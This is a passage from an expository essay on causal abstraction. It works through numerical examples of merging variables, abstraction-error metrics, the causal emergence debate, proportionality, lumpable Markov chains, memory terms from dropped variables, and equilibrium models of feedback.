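| 2 | Cheap | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | Expensive | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An analyst merges plans 1 and 2 into "cheap" and wants to know how likely a claim is to succeed if someone gets a cheap plan. The condition fails because the probability is 0.9 under plan 1 and 0.1 under plan 2.

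Xia and Bareinboim's repair is to treat "give this person a cheap plan" as a random choice between the two plans, using the proportions in which the person's own company already sells them. At company 1, 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80% of cheap plans are plan 1. The probability that a claim succeeds is therefore

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

At company 2, only 20% of cheap plans are plan 1, so the probability is

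0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

If each company has half the customers, the overall probability is 0.5. Xia and Bareinboim calculate 0.596 because they use a 70% to 30% split, although their main text specifies an even one.

They call the resulting coarse model a projected abstraction. It has an extra outside factor that determines whether a cheap plan is plan 1 or plan 2. They prove that such a model can be built from any detailed model of the kind they study, and that it correctly answers every question about observations, interventions and counterfactuals that can be asked in coarse terms. The answers are correct for the random choice that now defines the intervention.

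They considered other definitions. The analyst could choose one of the plans arbitrarily or toss a fair coin, but neither has much to do with what "cheap" means in practice. The analyst could also give each person the cheap plan they would have had anyway. This is appealing, but it is undefined for people who would have bought the expensive plan. The answer would also depend on whatever led each person to their plan, which the analyst usually can't observe.

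The repair is useful for some decisions but not others. If a regulator moves people from expensive plans to cheap ones, and company 1 keeps selling its two cheap plans in the same proportions, 74% of claims from its transferred customers will succeed. But if the company responds by selling only plan 2, the figure will be 10%. Also, no individual customer has a plan that pays out 74% of the time.

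If we measure distance as the difference between two probabilities, we can calculate the error for each plan. An analyst who ignores the company predicts 0.5 and is off by 0.4 for either plan. An analyst who knows the plan is from company 1 predicts 0.74 and is off by 0.16 for plan 1 and 0.64 for plan 2. Since 80% of the company's cheap plans are plan 1, the average error is 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.256. Including the company therefore lowers the average error from 0.4 to 0.256 but raises the worst-case error from 0.4 to 0.64.

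The example also shows that error and information loss are different. If we know only that a customer of company 1 has a cheap plan, we lack about 0.72 bits of information about which plan it is. We would lack the same amount if claims under plan 2 succeeded 90% of the time, but then merging the plans would cause no error.

The same repair, applied to total cholesterol, would give the observed rate of 0.609 as the effect of setting the total to medium. A projected abstraction is an improvement because it makes the assumption about the mix of HDL and LDL explicit, but a doctor can't use it to decide which drug to prescribe.

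### How merging creates confounding

In the detailed insurance model, the company affects claims only through the plan. A claim under plan 1 has a 0.9 probability of success, whichever company sold the plan. In the coarse model, a claim under a cheap plan has a 0.74 probability of success at company 1 and 0.26 at company 2, so the company seems to affect claims directly. The two companies handle claims under the same plan identically, but company 1 might appear to treat its customers more fairly.

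The coarse graph needs a new arrow from the company to the claim. Without it, the graph would imply that the company makes no difference once we set the price category. The arrow is correct in the coarse model because knowing the company improves the prediction, but it is not evidence of a further mechanism, such as stricter staff at company 2.

The missing detail can also bias a simple comparison. Suppose company 1 sells cheap plans to 80% of its customers and company 2 to only 20%, while the mix of plans 1 and 2 within each company stays the same. Company 1 now has 80% of all cheap customers, so the success rate among them is

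0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.644

Under Xia and Bareinboim's definition, the effect of giving everyone a cheap plan is still 0.5, because half of all customers belong to each company. The analyst has to calculate the rate for each company and then average the two. The detailed model would not require this step, because the success rate among people with plan 1 is the effect of plan 1.

The right figure depends on what the intervention means. The 0.5 figure assumes that each person gets a cheap plan from their own company. If a government instead drew each person's plan at random from all the cheap plans now in force, the right answer would be 0.644, and the simple comparison would have no bias. When merging makes an intervention ambiguous, we can't say whether there is confounding until someone specifies how to carry it out.

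Xia and Bareinboim give rules for the links that merging can add:

| Links in the original graph | What has to be added when X merges values with different effects |
|---|---|
| Z causes X, and X causes Y | An arrow from Z to Y |
| X causes both Z and Y | A hidden common cause of Z and Y |
| Z and X share a hidden cause, and X causes Y | Hidden common causes of Z and Y, and of X and Y |

The second rule explains why, in the cholesterol example, people with medium total cholesterol were less likely to have heart disease if they had Disease 1. HDL affects both diseases but is no longer in the model after the merging, so it becomes a hidden common cause. Rubenstein and colleagues' rule for dropping a variable that affects several others has the same basis, but here the modeller drops only part of a variable.

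The third rule can do the most damage. Xia and Bareinboim describe a version of the insurance example in which the records list each person's hospital but not their company. The company is then a hidden influence on both the price category and the success of claims, so the analyst can't correct for it by calculating separate rates for each company.

An experiment tested the first rule with pictures of handwritten digits in various colours. The digit affects the picture, the picture determines a colour label, and the coarse model records only whether the picture is light or dark. A model that used the original graph kept giving the wrong answer however much data it had. A model with the added arrow improved as the data increased, and had a smaller error than a model that used the full pictures. The data were artificial and the graph was known, so the experiment confirms the theory but doesn't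 show how often researchers could identify the necessary arrows in practice.

### Ten systems with known explanations

Measuring abstraction error requires a detailed model that is known to be right, which scientists studying a brain or an economy don't have. One alternative is to test their methods on something people built. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard causal and statistical methods of neuroscience to a computer chip. They could observe every part of the chip, and its engineers had organised it into a clear hierarchy of modules. The methods still failed to recover its meaningful high-level properties. If these methods can fail on a chip whose workings are known, a plausible result from a brain is weak evidence that the explanation is right.

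*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to test the measures themselves. It uses ten simulated systems, each with a coarse explanation that researchers already accept. One simulates individual gas particles, and its explanation is the ideal gas law. Another simulates individual predators and prey, and its explanation is a pair of equations for the two populations. The others include heat flow, a gene network, logic circuits and the MOS 6502 processor, simulated transistor by transistor.

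For each system, they made invalid versions by altering the detailed model, the coarse model, the map between them or the conditions of use. They then applied more than thirty metrics to the valid and invalid explanations. A good metric should give a low error to the first and a high error to the second. The metrics fell into four groups:

- Observational metrics compare the outputs of the two models in ordinary use.
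- Functional metrics compare how the outputs respond to changes in the inputs.
- Information-theoretic metrics compare what the models' internal states encode.
- Causal metrics compare what happens when someone intervenes inside the models.

Only the causal metrics reliably separated valid from invalid explanations. Many of the other metrics worked for only some kinds of system, and several assigned high errors to valid explanations.

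Six smaller tests show how the causal metrics differ. In each test, the invalid explanation cannot be told apart from the valid one in ordinary use, or fails only under particular interventions. Observational metrics were therefore bound to perform poorly, and comparing the causal metrics with each other is more informative.

One of these metrics is interchange intervention accuracy, developed for neural networks. An interchange intervention copies part of a network's internal state from one run into another, as in the task with two pairs of objects. The metric measures how often the network and the proposed explanation then give matching outputs. Méloux and colleagues compared it with their own metric, the causal abstraction error, which averages the distance between the two models' results over randomly chosen interventions. They used it both with and without a test of the variables that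 the explanation leaves out.

| What the invalid explanation gets wrong | Interchange accuracy | Causal abstraction error without omitted variables | Causal abstraction error with omitted variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores a resource that changes the prey population | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Ignores a backup path to the output | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Gives an intermediate variable the wrong value | Missed | Detected | Detected |
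| Treats a side effect as a cause of the output | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Is wrong about a state that ordinary inputs never produce | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Leaves out a real cause of the output | Missed | Detected | Detected |

The third test shows how an explanation can match every output and still be wrong. In the detailed model, an input x produces m = 2x, and m produces z = m + 3. The explanation has m = 3x and z = (2/3)·m + 3, so both give z = 2x + 3. An interchange intervention can't reveal the mistake. If we copy m from a run with x = 2 into another run, m is 4 in the detailed model and 6 in the explanation, but z is 7 in both. Setting m to 6 in both models reveals the mistake, because z is 9 in the detailed model and 7 in the explanation.

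### Testing the variables that a model leaves out

An explanation that leaves out variables implies that they don't matter. Méloux and colleagues point out that this is a strong empirical claim, and that most earlier measures of abstraction error did not test the modeller's list of relevant variables.

In the test with the backup path, the explanation is that X causes M and M causes Y, which leaves out two variables, a and b. In the invalid case, the real rule is that Y is on if M is on, or if exactly one of a and b is on. As long as a and b match, Y follows M, and no intervention on X or M will reveal the error. If M is off and someone turns on only a, Y turns on, although the explanation predicts that it will stay off.

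The full version of the metric therefore sometimes randomizes the omitted variables as well. If omitting them was correct, this won't change the coarse results. In the tests with the resource and the backup path, only the versions of the metric that randomized the omitted variables detected the problem.

Whether the backup path makes the explanation bad still depends on how the explanation is used. Someone who only sets X, in a machine where a and b always match, will never get a wrong prediction from it, but a technician who replaces the part that controls a might. Randomly changing omitted variables can also overstate the error of a good explanation. In the test with the state that ordinary inputs never produce, these changes sometimes pushed the detailed model into unusual conditions, which raised the valid explanation's error and made it harder to tell the two explanations apart.

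The measured error also depends on how interventions are chosen. One version of the metric starts with a coarse intervention and uses a random detailed way of carrying it out. The other starts with a detailed intervention and translates it into coarse terms. Both give zero error for a perfect explanation but can differ otherwise. When a causal rule in the explanation of the gene network was reversed, the first version gave a higher error than the second because it intervened directly on the coarse states that exposed the mistake.

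About 30 interventions were enough to detect most of the invalid explanations, but the number needed depends on how often an explanation is wrong. Méloux and colleagues tested this dependence with a neural network that ranks the numbers in a list. The invalid explanation was wrong only when the smallest number came first, which happens one time in ten for a list of ten numbers. Detecting it with 95% reliability took about 2.5 interventions per number in the list, or 25 for ten numbers. Detecting an explanation that fails once in a thousand interventions would take thousands of interventions. Even if each failure had the maximum error of 1, the average error would be 0.001, far below the 0.10 that the benchmark allows for a valid explanation. An engineer worried about rare disasters would therefore need to know the worst-case error, which random sampling can easily miss.

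The benchmark's result has other limitations. The benchmark's designers also created the winning metric, and they set the thresholds for high and low errors after seeing the scores. Only two of the ten systems, the logic circuit and the gene network, have omitted variables to test, so much of the evidence for testing such variables comes from the small artificial examples. All the coarse models are deterministic, and the designers chose each system because it has a clean explanation, which a brain or an economy may not have.

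The metric can evaluate a proposed coarse model and abstraction map, but it can't find good ones. Sutter and colleagues' triviality result suggests that a sufficiently complicated map might still pass. Méloux and colleagues reduce this risk by requiring each coarse variable to summarise a separate group of detailed variables, but they acknowledge that some risk remains.

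## Whether a coarser model can say more about causes

Measures of abstraction error use the detailed model as the standard, so a coarse model can at best match it. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and others have argued that a coarse model can do better, because its causes can be more informative than the detailed model's. A basic theorem of information theory at first seems to rule this out.

### Merging states can't add information

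The theorem is the data-processing inequality. Suppose X is the detailed state of a system, Y is something we want to predict, and T is a summary calculated from X alone. Then

I(T; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information. Anyone who knows X can calculate T, so learning T as well can't help them predict Y. *Emergence as the conversion of information* describes a reductionist view that fits this result, on which coarse descriptions are useful only because people have limited computing power.

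A cat lives in a flat with four rooms. The doors between rooms 1, 2 and 3 are open, and every minute a cat in one of those rooms picks one of the three at random, possibly the one it is already in. Room 4 is shut, so a cat that starts there stays there. If the cat is equally likely to start in any room, knowing its starting room gives 0.81 bits of information about which room it will be in a minute later. Knowing only whether the starting room's number is odd or even gives 0.31 bits.

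However, knowing only whether the cat is in room 4 still gives 0.81 bits. Rooms 1, 2 and 3 all lead to the same probabilities for the next minute, so knowing which of them the cat is in doesn't improve the prediction. The physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced a general version of this idea in 1989, and Crutchfield later developed the mathematics with Cosma Shalizi. Two histories of a system belong to the same predictive state if they give the same probabilities for everything that could happen afterwards. Merging all such histories, and no others, produces the smallest summary that keeps all the information useful for prediction. The flat has two predictive states, "room 4" and "elsewhere".

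Many systems can't be simplified this neatly. One example is a machine that can be idle, running or broken. An idle machine never breaks within the next hour, a running one breaks with probability 0.2, and a broken one stays broken. A machine that doesn't break is equally likely to be idle or running an hour later. Idle and running are different predictive states, so merging them into "working" loses information. If all three states are equally likely, the information the current state gives about the state an hour later falls from 0.73 to 0.66 bits.

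The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed in 1999, is a way to decide whether such a loss is worthwhile. It looks for the summary T that minimises

I(X; T) − β·I(T; Y)

The first term measures how much detail the summary keeps, the second measures how well it predicts Y, and β is how many bits of detail one bit of prediction is worth. Merging idle and running removes about two thirds of a bit of detail and loses 0.07 bits of prediction, so it is better than keeping all three states if β is below about 9.3. If β is below about 1.4, keeping no information is better still.

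If its objective has no term for prediction, a search for a good coarse model can return an empty one, like the blank row for rule 110. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) gives an example in which a simplified model of smoking and health has an abstraction error of about 0.385, while a trivial model that carries no information has an error of zero.

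### Effective information

In 2013, Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed scoring causal models by their effective information, and showed that a coarse model can score higher than the detailed model it summarises. They called this causal emergence. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, sets out the calculation. The modeller sets the system to each of its n states with equal probability and looks at what happens next. The effective information is the mutual information between the state chosen and the state that follows:

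EI = (1/n) Σ D(next state after do(s) ‖ average next state)

Here the sum runs over the states s, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p log₂(p/q)

A state adds a lot to effective information if setting it produces an effect that the other states rarely produce. For example, a switch that turns a bulb on or off has 1 bit of effective information, and a dial that reliably sets 256 levels of brightness has 8 bits.

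For the cat, the modeller puts it in each room a quarter of the time. A minute later it is again equally likely to be in any of the four. A cat placed in room 1, 2 or 3 will be in each of those rooms with probability 1/3, so the divergence is log₂((1/3)/(1/4)), or about 0.415 bits. A cat placed in room 4 will certainly still be there, so the divergence is log₂(1/(1/4)) = 2 bits. The effective information of the detailed model is therefore

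(3 × 0.415 + 2) / 4 = 0.81 bits

The coarse model has only two states, "room 4" and "elsewhere", and each always leads to itself. Its effective information is 1 bit, which is higher than the finer model's 0.81 bits.

Hoel explains such gains by splitting effective information into size and effectiveness. Size is log₂ n. Effectiveness runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a state has random effects or when different states lead to the same result. Merging the rooms in the detailed model of the cat halves the size, from 2 bits to 1, but more than doubles the effectiveness, from 0.41 to 1.

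The same can happen in a deterministic system. In a network of six logic gates, many states lead to the same next state, and the detailed model scores 2.43 bits while a coarse version scores 3 bits.

Hoel compares this to sending messages over a noisy channel. A sender could use the cat's four rooms as four symbols, but a recipient who looked a minute later couldn't tell rooms 1, 2 and 3 apart. If the sender uses only "room 4" and "elsewhere", every message gets through correctly. A channel's capacity is the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably. Hoel argues that some systems have a causal capacity that only a coarse model fully uses.

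### Changing the interventions changes the score

Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, argue that this account depends too much on which interventions the modeller assumes. The two scores for the cat come from different experiments. For the detailed model, the modeller puts the cat in each room a quarter of the time. For the coarse model, the cat goes into room 4 half the time and into each of the other rooms one sixth of the time. Scoring both models under both experiments shows how much this matters:

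| | Each room 1/4 of the time | Room 4 half the time, the others 1/6 each |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed model | 0.81 bits | 1 bit |
| Coarse model | 0.81 bits | 1 bit |

In the second experiment, the divergence for rooms 1, 2 and 3 is log₂((1/3)/(1/6)) = 1 bit, and for room 4 it is log₂(1/(1/2)) = 1 bit, so the detailed model also scores 1 bit. The whole gain comes from putting the cat in room 4 more often.

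This holds in general. By the data-processing inequality, the detailed model scores at least as high as the coarse one for any fixed distribution of interventions, so the coarse model can score higher only if the distribution changes. The gain can then be as large as we like. If the flat had 1,000 rooms and only one was shut, the detailed model would score about 0.011 bits because the experiment would rarely use the shut room, while the coarse model would still score 1 bit.

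Merging the three rooms in the cat example loses nothing, but merging the machine's "idle" and "running" states does lose something. It still raises the machine's effective information from 0.73 to 0.76 bits, and no other merging scores higher. If we use the coarse model's interventions for both models, the detailed model scores higher, at 0.81 bits. The coarse model gives a working machine a 10% chance of breaking in the next hour, but the real chance is zero if the machine is idle and 20% if it is running. An owner who chose the coarse model for its higher effective information would not know that an idle machine won't break in the next hour.

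Eberhardt and Lee object to this kind of ambiguous intervention. Hoel defines setting a merged state as an equal mixture of setting each state inside it. That gives "set the machine to working" a definite effect, but only because the definition specifies the mixture. Eberhardt and Lee compare this to assuming that every intervention on total cholesterol is half an intervention on HDL and half on LDL. They also show that the order of simplification matters. In one of their three-state systems, finding the best coarse model and then looking two steps ahead gives different states from doing the same steps in reverse order.

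Leaving states out can also raise effective information. Hoel describes a system with eight states. Six of them lead to any of the eight at random, and the other two never change. Dropping the six random states raises the effective information from 0.63 to 1 bit. Hoel counts this as causal emergence, but the smaller model can't predict anything about a system in one of the six dropped states.

Hoel anticipated part of this criticism and replied that nature may act on a system in the proportions that suit a coarse model. That is possible, but as Eberhardt and Lee point out, someone would have to check it for each system. A channel's capacity assumes that the sender uses the channel in the best possible way, and real senders often use it differently.

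The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also criticised the theory, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*. Hoel replied in *a primer on causal emergence* that Aaronson had misunderstood it. A later paper, *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022), accepts one of Aaronson's points, that a coarse model has no higher overall effective information if we use the observed frequencies of states, but answers that mutual information is not traditionally a measure of causation. That reply is fair for observational data, but the table about the cat uses interventions throughout, and the coarse model's advantage still disappears.

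Hoel's supporters can also point to *Consilience in Causation*, which reports causal emergence under more than a dozen measures of causation and finds effective information the most conservative of them. According to the paper, the measures agree because they all respond to the randomness of effects and to how often different causes share an effect, and merging can reduce both. Because the measures share these ingredients, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent measures would be.

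Another difficulty is where the randomness comes from. Hoel accepts that causal emergence is impossible if each detailed state leads to exactly one next state that no other state leads to. The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* gives a gas as a typical case of causal emergence, because the molecules seem to move at random while temperature and pressure follow exact equations. But in classical physics, an isolated gas is deterministic and reversible, and the randomness comes from details that nobody has tracked. A coarse model of such a gas could therefore say more about causes only if the detailed model had already left something out.

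Hoel has since revised the theory. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) calls the first version incomplete, partly because it relied on effective information, which the new paper says underestimates causal emergence. The journal version, *Quantifying emergent complexity*, looks for what each scale adds to a system's causal workings, and argues that prediction is not the same as causation. Someone who knew every particle in a room could in theory predict a thermostat's reading but would have a poor understanding of its causes. This claim is different from saying that the coarse model contains more information. It is also more defensible, because the data-processing inequality limits how well a summary can predict but doesn't determine which description explains best.

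*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) describes later work that still requires a coarse model to score highly on effective information, but also requires its states to predict the detailed ones to a set accuracy. That would exclude the model of the 1,000-room flat if the required accuracy were high enough, since "elsewhere" is a poor predictor of which of 999 rooms the cat is in.

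### Causes at the grain that matters

The thermostat example is closer to an older defence of coarse causes, the principle of proportionality, which the philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed in 1992. It holds that a cause should include the details that matter to the effect and leave out the rest. In Yablo's example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and nothing else pecks at a scarlet paint chip. By this principle, it is better to say that she pecked because the chip was red than because it was scarlet, since she would have pecked at a crimson chip too.

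Proportionality favors the coarse description because it leaves out irrelevant detail, even if it contains no more information than the fine one. Suppose a chip is equally likely to be any of eight shades, two of them red. Knowing the exact shade gives 0.81 bits about whether Sophie will peck, and so does knowing only whether the chip is red.

In *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, McDonald defends James Woodward's version of proportionality, in which changes in the cause should line up with changes in the effect. Switching a chip between red and not red always changes what Sophie does, but switching it from taupe to cyan doesn't. Some philosophers, including McDonald, think only proportional variables are genuine causes, while others think proportionality just makes for better explanations.

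The philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall objected that a variable with only the values "scarlet" and "cyan" also passes the test, since switching between them always changes whether Sophie pecks. McDonald replies that a variable's values must cover every relevant possibility. A chip could be beige, so the two-colour variable is unsuitable unless the chip comes from a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan. This answers the objection but makes the right grain depend on which alternatives the modeller takes seriously.

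Socrates's death is a harder case for the same reply. He drank hemlock and died, but he would also have died if he had eaten the leaves. Strictly, then, the proportional cause seems to be consuming hemlock, and "drinking hemlock killed him" looks false. McDonald argues that people who say drinking hemlock killed him are comparing drinking it with not drinking it, and aren't considering the leaves. Critics answer that people agree about such examples even when nobody has specified the alternatives. For someone deciding what to do, the list of alternatives matters more than this dispute. A guard who wanted to save Socrates, for example, would need to know that eating the leaves would also kill him.

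Proportionality and effective information can lead to different models. For predicting breakdowns, proportionality keeps "idle" and "running" apart because they have different effects, whereas effective information merges them. Proportionality also lets the modeller simplify the cause and the effect separately, which Hoel's original method doesn't allow. In Eberhardt and Lee's example of a penalty kick, predicting exactly where the ball will cross the line takes a precise description of the kick, but a goalkeeper who only needs to know whether to dive left or right can use a much coarser one.

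The philosopher David Kinney and the psychologist Tania Lombrozo have run experiments to test whether people choose causal descriptions in a similar way. Their theory treats the choice as a trade-off between simplicity and the value of information for a decision. Consistent with this, participants generally preferred simpler causal models, but were less willing to accept one that left out information that would have helped them decide. The experiments are evidence about what people prefer, and people can only choose to keep information that they know they will need.

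### When merging variables corrects a prediction

Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, give another reason to use a coarse model. It may correctly predict effects of actions that the detailed model gets wrong. They start from a problem with testing causal models. Suppose a model predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. A researcher does something that makes B equal to 5, and A changes. The modeller can always say that the researcher must have interfered with A as well, so the experiment wasn't the intervention the model describes.

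If modellers accept an action as an intervention only when its results match their model's predictions, no experiment can refute the model. Every causal model that fits the observational data then counts as correct. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that four reasonable requirements for matching actions to interventions lead to this circular rule. Two of them are that an action with the same results as an intervention should count as that intervention, and that one action shouldn't count as two interventions with different effects.

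At least one requirement therefore has to go. If we drop the second, an action can count as do(X1 = 1) when it sets X1 to 1, even if it changes other variables too. Experiments can then refute a model, but some sensible models fail. In one of the paper's examples, X1 and X2 are independent, each with an average of 0, and

X3 = X1 + X2 + U3

where U3 is an outside factor that also averages 0. Suppose someone sets X1 to 1 and X2 to 3. X3 will average 4. The action counts as do(X1 = 1), for which the detailed model predicts an average of only 1, because it assumes that X2 has been left alone. A coarse model that replaces X1 and X2 with their total predicts 4. It is right for every action in the example, since each one affects X3 only through the total.

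The coarse model removes the chance of describing the action incompletely, but it adds no information. Someone who knows that the action set both variables can use do(X1 = 1, X2 = 3) in the detailed model and also get 4. Merging the variables works here because X1 and X2 have equal effects on X3, as the two fertilisers had on the combined yield when averaging was exact. When the effects are unequal, as with HDL and LDL, merging can introduce an error.

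Correct prediction in this sense is also different from exact abstraction. The model with the total fails Beckers and Halpern's test for an abstraction because setting X1 alone has no translation into the coarse model. Another model passes the test but still mispredicts. It represents a variable's four equally likely values as the two-digit binary numbers 00, 01, 10 and 11, and treats the digits as independent variables. Setting the original variable to its lowest value makes both digits 0. If that counts as setting the second digit to 0, the two-digit model wrongly predicts that the first digit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. The test doesn't detect this error because it checks only interventions that set both digits together.

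## What is lost when change over time is simplified

Most of the examples so far involved a single moment or a single step. People also use coarse models to predict many steps in a row, and the details they leave out keep changing. A merging that gives the right average over one step can therefore cause large errors over twelve steps.

### How merging states creates memory

A hypothetical temp has jobs that always last exactly one month. She is in state A during her first month out of work, state B during any later month out of work, and state C during a month in work.

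- C always leads to A.
- A leads to C with probability 0.9, and otherwise to B.
- B leads to C with probability 0.1, and otherwise she stays in B.

This is a Markov chain, so next month's probabilities depend only on her current state and not on how she got there. Suppose an analyst merges A and B into "out of work". Her chance of leaving the merged state is 0.9 when she arrives and 0.1 in every month afterwards. The analyst now has to know how long she has been out of work to predict what she will do next, so the merged system is no longer a Markov chain.

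In the long run, she spends a third of her months in each state. Half of her months out of work are therefore first months, and her average chance of finding a job is 0.5. A coarse model that always uses 0.5 correctly predicts that the average spell out of work lasts two months. But it also predicts that only 0.5^12 of spells, or 1 in 4,096, will last longer than a year. The true proportion is 0.1 × 0.9^11, or about 3.1%, which is nearly 130 times as high.

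The mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell found the condition that rules this out for every starting state. It is called lumpability, and Atay, Banisch and colleagues (2016), in *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics*, restate it. For any two states x and x′ in the same group, and for every group H,

P(next state is in H | x) = P(next state is in H | x′)

The cat in the four-room flat meets this condition if we merge rooms 1, 2 and 3, but the temp does not, because 0.9 and 0.1 differ. Her case is typical, since merging states usually destroys the Markov property, as *Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024) notes.

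Whether a merging works can depend on who interacts with whom. Suppose four people each hold an opinion, yes or no, and at each step a random pair meets and one copies the other. We track only the number who say yes. If any two people can meet, a count of two always has a 2/3 chance of changing, because 4 of the 6 possible pairs disagree. If the four sit in a row and only neighbours can meet, the chance also depends on their order. The count changes with probability 1/3 for yes, yes, no, no, where one of the three neighbouring pairs disagrees, and with certainty for yes, no, yes, no, where all three disagree.

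A merged system can look memoryless in the data and still give wrong answers about interventions. The machine described earlier has a 20% chance of breaking in the next hour if it is running and no chance if it is idle. If it starts equally likely to be idle or running, the two remain equally likely for as long as it works. Its chance of breaking in the next hour is then 10% whatever its history, so no amount of data would reveal a memory. But if the owner switches it to idle, the chance is zero for the next hour and 10% in each hour after that.

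*Weak lumping of left-invariant random walks on left cosets of finite groups* (2024) distinguishes strong lumping, which is Kemeny and Snell's condition and works for every starting distribution, from weak lumping, which may work only for some, as it does for the machine. Someone who plans to intervene usually needs strong lumping, because an intervention can put the system in a state or mix of states it would not otherwise have been in.

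Atay and colleagues also prove that the history of the coarse states can't add more information about the next coarse state than the current detailed state would. For the temp, the two are equal. When she is out of work, her history reveals whether she is in A or B, so it gives the same information on next month as knowing her current state, about 0.53 bits. For the machine, knowing whether it is idle or running gives 0.11 bits, while its history gives none.

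### Turning dropped variables into memory and noise

The physicists Hazime Mori and Robert Zwanzig developed a general method for removing variables from a system while keeping its equations correct. It replaces each dropped variable with its causes.

Suppose an office has a thick wall that absorbs heat. Every hour, the wall's temperature W moves halfway towards the air temperature A, and the next air temperature is 0.8·A + 0.2·W. Someone who has only an air thermometer wants an equation without W. The wall's temperature depends on the air an hour ago and the wall an hour ago, which in turn depended on the air and the wall an hour before that. Repeating the substitution gives

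W now = ½·(A one hour ago) + ¼·(A two hours ago) + ⅛·(A three hours ago) + … + (½)^t · (W at the start)

where t is the number of hours since the start. Putting this into the equation for the air produces three parts: the current air temperature, a memory of past air temperatures, and a contribution from the wall's unknown starting temperature. Physicists call the last part noise. Nothing about it is random, but someone who doesn't know how warm the wall was at the start has to treat it as random.

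The resulting equation is still right if someone opens a window, because the wall responds to cold air the same way whatever made the air cold. But it fails if someone cools the wall directly with water. The equation uses past air temperatures to calculate the wall's temperature, which they no longer determine.

Ma, Wang and E (2018), in *Model Reduction with Memory and the Machine Learning of Dynamical Systems*, derive the same three parts for a pair of linear equations in continuous time. The method also covers non-linear systems, though the memory is then much harder to calculate. Chorin and Stinis, in *Problem reduction, renormalization, and memory*, explain the memory with billiard balls. If we follow only three of the balls on a table, the second ball may hit the seventh, which we are not following, and the seventh may later hit the third. The third ball's motion then depends on where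 the second ball was earlier.

Ma and colleagues point out that solving the exact equation takes nearly as much computation as solving the full system, because the memory and the noise together contain everything about the dropped variables. Approximating the memory or leaving it out reduces the work.

Leaving out the memory term can be a serious mistake. Chorin and Stinis describe two connected oscillators, like weights on springs, where the starting state of the first is known and that of the second is random. Solving the full equations for many possible starting states of the second, and then averaging the results, gives a motion that dies away, because the starting information becomes less and less useful. Averaging the equations first, and then solving them, gives a motion that goes on forever. The second calculation is quite accurate at the beginning, so a short test would not reveal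 the problem. *Renormalized Reduced Order Models with Memory for Long Time Prediction* (2017) similarly finds that a reduced model can need its memory term even when that term is very small.

### When fast parts average out

In 1961, the economists Herbert Simon and Albert Ando described a class of systems in which a coarse model works well. In these systems, which they called nearly decomposable, the parts form groups, with strong links inside each group and weak links between groups.

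Simon's example is a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. Suppose a temperature difference between two cubicles in the same room halves every ten minutes, while a difference between two rooms halves every day. After two hours, the difference between the cubicles has halved 12 times and is about 1/4,000 of what it was, while the difference between the rooms has shrunk by only about 6%. From then on, one average temperature per room is enough to predict how heat moves through the building.

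This works because the cubicles' starting temperatures stop mattering before the rooms' temperatures have changed much. The same idea justifies treating dropped variables as random noise with no memory. According to *Machine learning memory kernels as closure for non-Markovian stochastic processes* (2019), that treatment requires the kept and dropped variables either to have very different time scales or to be only weakly linked.

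This simplification can fail in several ways. If differences between the rooms halved every 20 minutes, temperatures within each room would still be evening out while the rooms' averages changed. If someone turned on a heater in one cubicle, the room's average would not help predict that cubicle's temperature five minutes later. And if someone propped open the doors between the rooms, that intervention would make the weak links strong and remove the reason for using averages.

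Many systems have no gap between fast and slow processes. A turbulent river has eddies of every size from a few millimetres to the width of the river, so there is no obvious place to separate the two. Chorin and Stinis complain that researchers often assume a memory that vanishes instantly, as if it were an obvious property of random systems. Berni Alder and Thomas Wainwright had demonstrated a long memory in a typical physical system nearly 40 years earlier.

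### Feedback as a loop in the graph

Another way to simplify time is to leave it out and model only the state in which a system settles. Imagine two shops that sell the same thing. Every week, each shop sets its price at £4 plus half of the other's price from the week before. If p and q are the two prices, then

next p = 4 + q/2  
next q = 4 + p/2

The causal graph of the weekly prices has no loops, because last week's prices affect this week's and never the reverse. Both prices settle at £8. A model of the settled prices leaves out the weeks and has only two equations, p = 4 + q/2 and q = 4 + p/2. Each price is now a cause of the other, so the graph has a loop and is called cyclic. The loop appears because the model merges all the weeks into one, not because an effect comes before its cause.

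Suppose a regulator holds the first shop's price at £12. In the week-by-week model, the second shop moves to 4 + 12/2 = £10 and stays there. The cyclic model gives the same answer in one step. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that models of this kind are exact transformations of the week-by-week version if interventions fix a variable for all time, the outside factors stay constant, and the weekly equations are a contraction, meaning that any two starting points get closer together at every step.

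Without the last condition, the equilibrium equations can have a solution that the system never reaches. If each shop charged £4 plus one and a half times the other's price, the equations would give a settled price of −£8, while the actual prices would rise without limit.

The equilibrium model also loses the speed of adjustment. If a shop gives its own last price a weight of a and its rival's a weight of b, and adds a fixed amount E, its settled price is

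p = (b·q + E) / (1 − a)

Suppose each shop charged £2 plus half its own last price plus a quarter of its rival's. The equilibrium formula would still be p = 4 + q/2. But if both prices started £4 too high, they would take between seven and eight weeks to come within 50p of equilibrium, instead of three. The regulator couldn't learn from the equilibrium model how long to wait for an effect, or what would happen if the price were held at £12 for only one week.

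### A bath that overflows

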